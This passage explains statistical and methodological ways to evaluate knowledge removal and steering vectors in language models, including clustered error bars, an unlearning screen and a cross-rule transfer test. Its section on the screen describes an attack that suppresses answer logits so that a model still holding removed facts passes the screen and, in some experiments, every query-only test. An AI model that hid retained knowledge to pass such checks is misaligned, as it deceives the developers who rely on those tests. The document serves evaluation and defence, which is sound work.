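Here m is the number of paraphrases per fact and ρ is the correlation between results for the same fact. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. The interval then extends 4.4 points on either side.

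The same formula shows that adding facts helps much more than adding paraphrases.

| Facts | Paraphrases per fact | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 333 | ± 4.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 364 | ± 4.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 667 | ± 3.1 points |

More paraphrases are still worth writing if they cover new families, since they may reveal failures that the first five missed.

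With real results, the developer doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which treats all prompts about one fact as a cluster. First subtract the overall average from each prompt's score, then add up these differences within each fact. The standard error is

√(sum over facts of (that fact's total)²) ÷ number of prompts

On three real benchmarks, the clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. The 1.88 figure comes from maths questions translated into several languages, so translations of a question belong in the same cluster as the original.

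With too few facts, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size. For larger tests, the Python library *evalci* (2026) can estimate the interval by resampling whole clusters.

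To compare two interventions, the developer should run both on the same prompts and analyse the difference prompt by prompt. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2.3 points and the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 if the developer ignores the pairing.

### Average and worst-case success

An average of 78% doesn't show how many facts the model gets right in every wording. If the five results for each fact were independent and equally likely to succeed, the share of facts that passed all five would be

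0.78⁵ = 29%

With a correlation of 0.5, about 58% of facts would pass in all five wordings and about 7% would fail in all five, under the beta-binomial model, a common model for clustered results. An average of 78% is possible even if no fact passes all five, provided almost every edit fails on exactly one paraphrase. The developer should therefore count the facts that pass all five and report this worst-case success rate alongside the average. Each fact contributes a single yes or no to the worst-case score, so the score needs no correction for clustering. With 200 facts, a score of 58% has an interval of about 7 points on either side.

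*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also defines accuracy by majority vote, which checks only a model's most frequent answer across wordings. This is a poor measure of an intervention because an edit that works for three of five wordings counts as a full success.

An intervention meant to remove a fact succeeds only if no wording recovers the fact. The wordings tested have to include other languages, because *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) found that, for every language it used as a starting point, some facts that had become inaccessible in that language were still accessible in a held-out one.

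A test with no failures also has a margin of error. If a safeguard blocks all 200 independent harmful requests in a test, the true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 1.5%. For 520 prompts, Kaur gives a corresponding limit of 0.57%. Neither limit applies to kinds of requests the test left out.

### Comparing a removal with a model that never learned the facts

The ideal reference for a removal is a model trained the same way but without the facts. Building one usually costs too much, but Yang and Yeung (2026) built one for each of the 45 experiments in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They used nine small open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds for each model.

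Each model was first trained on eight invented facts, four to remove later and four to keep, mixed with Wikipedia text. The reference model had the same training without the four facts to remove. Restoring the original model would have removed those four facts, but it would also have lost the four to keep. It would have been a perfect solution only if the training had contained just the facts to remove.

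Yang and Yeung then applied several removal methods at different settings, which produced 820 candidate models. A common way to judge such candidates is to compare their predictions with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. The researchers checked this method with paraphrases that they had never used in training or removal. They measured loss in nats:

loss in nats = −ln(probability of the correct answer)

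Candidates that the usual comparison rated as adequate matched the reference on the trained phrasings but still held the knowledge. On held-out paraphrases, their loss averaged 2.82 nats (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16) below the level for facts that a model had never learned. Each one-nat decrease in loss multiplies the probability of an answer by e, or about 2.7, so the correct answers were about 17 times as probable as they should have been (95% interval 12 to 24).

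Whether the effect carried over to new phrasings depended on the type of method. Gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to match its earlier predictions all minimise a loss on particular phrasings. Between 77% and 87% of the candidates from these methods failed a screen based on held-out paraphrases. Other methods changed the weights more directly, by subtracting the weight change associated with learning the facts or by switching off selected weights. Their effect carried over to new phrasings, but they damaged facts that the model should have kept. To catch both problems, a developer would have had to test new phrasings of the removed facts as well as the facts meant to be kept.

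### How the screen works

The screen compares the removed facts with other invented facts that the model never learned.

1. For each removed fact, measure the candidate's average loss on the held-out paraphrases and subtract the loss of the original model, from before it learned any of the facts.
2. Do the same for the comparison facts.
3. Rank all the differences together. If the candidate has retained the removed facts, their differences will tend to be lower than those of the comparison facts.
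4. Calculate how likely the removed facts would be to rank this low by chance. If this probability, the p-value, is small enough, reject the candidate.

The comparison facts help distinguish forgetting from general damage. A damaged model may have a high loss on the removed facts because it predicts all text badly, but then its loss on the comparison facts should also rise.

The number of comparison facts limits how small the p-value can be. Evidence of retained knowledge is strongest when the four removed facts have the four lowest ranks. With n comparison facts, the probability of this by chance is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose four ranks out of n + 4. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 candidates together, and their correction for multiple tests required a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 for the first rejection.

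| Comparison facts | Ways to choose the four ranks | Smallest possible p-value | Can the screen reject anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | No |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

With four comparison facts, every candidate would pass, however much knowledge it had retained. With 16, the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Adding comparison facts takes little compute, because the developer only runs the models on them and never trains on them. The screen needs at least eight to reject any candidate here, but eight may not be enough to detect a small amount of retained knowledge.

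### Why passing the screen doesn't prove removal

Yang and Yeung tested the screen on models whose status they knew, using six more families of phrasing they had set aside for this. In all 45 experiments the screen rejected the model that had learned the facts, and in 44 it accepted the retrained reference. The screen is therefore good at detecting a model that has forgotten nothing.

Passing the screen is weaker evidence, because four removed facts can be too few to detect a candidate that retains some knowledge. The screen also rejects only losses that are too low, so it accepts a candidate that suppresses the answers far more than a model that had never learned them would. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed had losses on the removed facts and the comparison facts that were equivalent to within 0.93 nats, the typical variation between independently retrained models.

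In a deliberate attack, the researchers subtracted 10 from the logits of the correct answers' tokens in a model that still retained the facts. The altered model passed the screen in 28 experiments, and in 12 of those it also passed every other test that only queried the model. Fine-tuning would probably have exposed the attack, because a model that retains the facts relearns the answers almost immediately.

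Fixed pass marks can also mislead by being too strict. Yang and Yeung originally combined the screen with fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on how far a model drifted after relearning the removed ones. The retrained reference met all the requirements in only one of 45 experiments. They then set the limits relative to the reference, allowing for variation between retrainings, and 38 of the 820 candidates passed. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen models, which had the loosest limits because their retrainings varied most. With the strictest limit applied to every family, only four passed. A developer who has a reference model should run it through the whole test before setting any pass mark.

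The comparison facts must also be as hard to guess as the removed ones. On TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the removed answers, because it could infer much of their content and style from other examples. The comparison questions had a loss of about 8 nats, so the screen rejected every candidate.

All of these models are small by current standards, and each experiment removed only four invented facts, so the percentages may differ for a large model with thousands of facts to remove. Testing held-out phrasings is useful for models of any size, because a method that trains on particular phrasings may act mainly on those.

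### Testing a steering vector where the model already succeeds

The attack on the screen changed which words the model produced without changing the information it had. Similarly, a steering vector meant to improve a model's reasoning may only make one answer more likely. It will then seem to work on every question where that answer is correct.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) proposes a test of whether an intervention reached the meaning, called Cross-Rule Transfer. Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. In the main test, it recognised none of 4,957 contradictions.

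The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on successes and failures. When they applied it only to the kinds of question the model had got wrong, accuracy rose to 100%. Cross-Rule Transfer then tests the vector's other effects.

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to every question about those rules, with nothing that switches it off when the model doesn't need it.
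3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count how many new errors are the answer that the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy collapses and most of the errors are that answer, treat the vector as a blanket bias toward it.

On 500 questions where the second statement did follow, steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model answered "contradiction" to two of these questions before steering and to 298 after.

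The way the researchers built the vector explains this. The model could succeed on a contradiction only by writing "contradiction", and it failed by writing "entailment", so the difference between success and failure was also the difference between two words. Two further experiments support this explanation. Steering only the label token restored full accuracy on contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it restored none. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as the steering vector.

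Unrelated prompts wouldn't reveal this bias, because "contradiction" is not a plausible answer to a question about boiling water. The test needs questions with the same possible answers as the target questions, including some whose correct answer is not the one the vector makes more likely. The vector must also improve the model's answers to the target questions, since a vector with no effect would pass Cross-Rule Transfer.

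The evidence comes mainly from one model with a billion parameters. A larger Qwen model was only 45.2% accurate on the supposedly easy rules, so it didn't qualify for the test. The paper is also inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but the table shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. The experiment shows that this vector acts as a blanket bias at 1.5, but not whether it also does so at lower strengths, so a developer should run the test at several strengths.

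Steering can also improve a score by changing the format of the answers. A DeepSeek model's score rose from 0% to 100% on two of the reasoning tests, but before steering, nearly all of its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Reporting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would reveal this.

Suppose a steering vector is meant to make a model withhold Mira Tolland's employer. To test it, the developer can keep the vector active and ask for other facts about her that the model already states reliably, such as her profession. If the model starts refusing these questions too, the vector is encouraging refusal regardless of the question. As a baseline, the developer can raise the logit of the first word of a refusal and see whether this simple change works as well.
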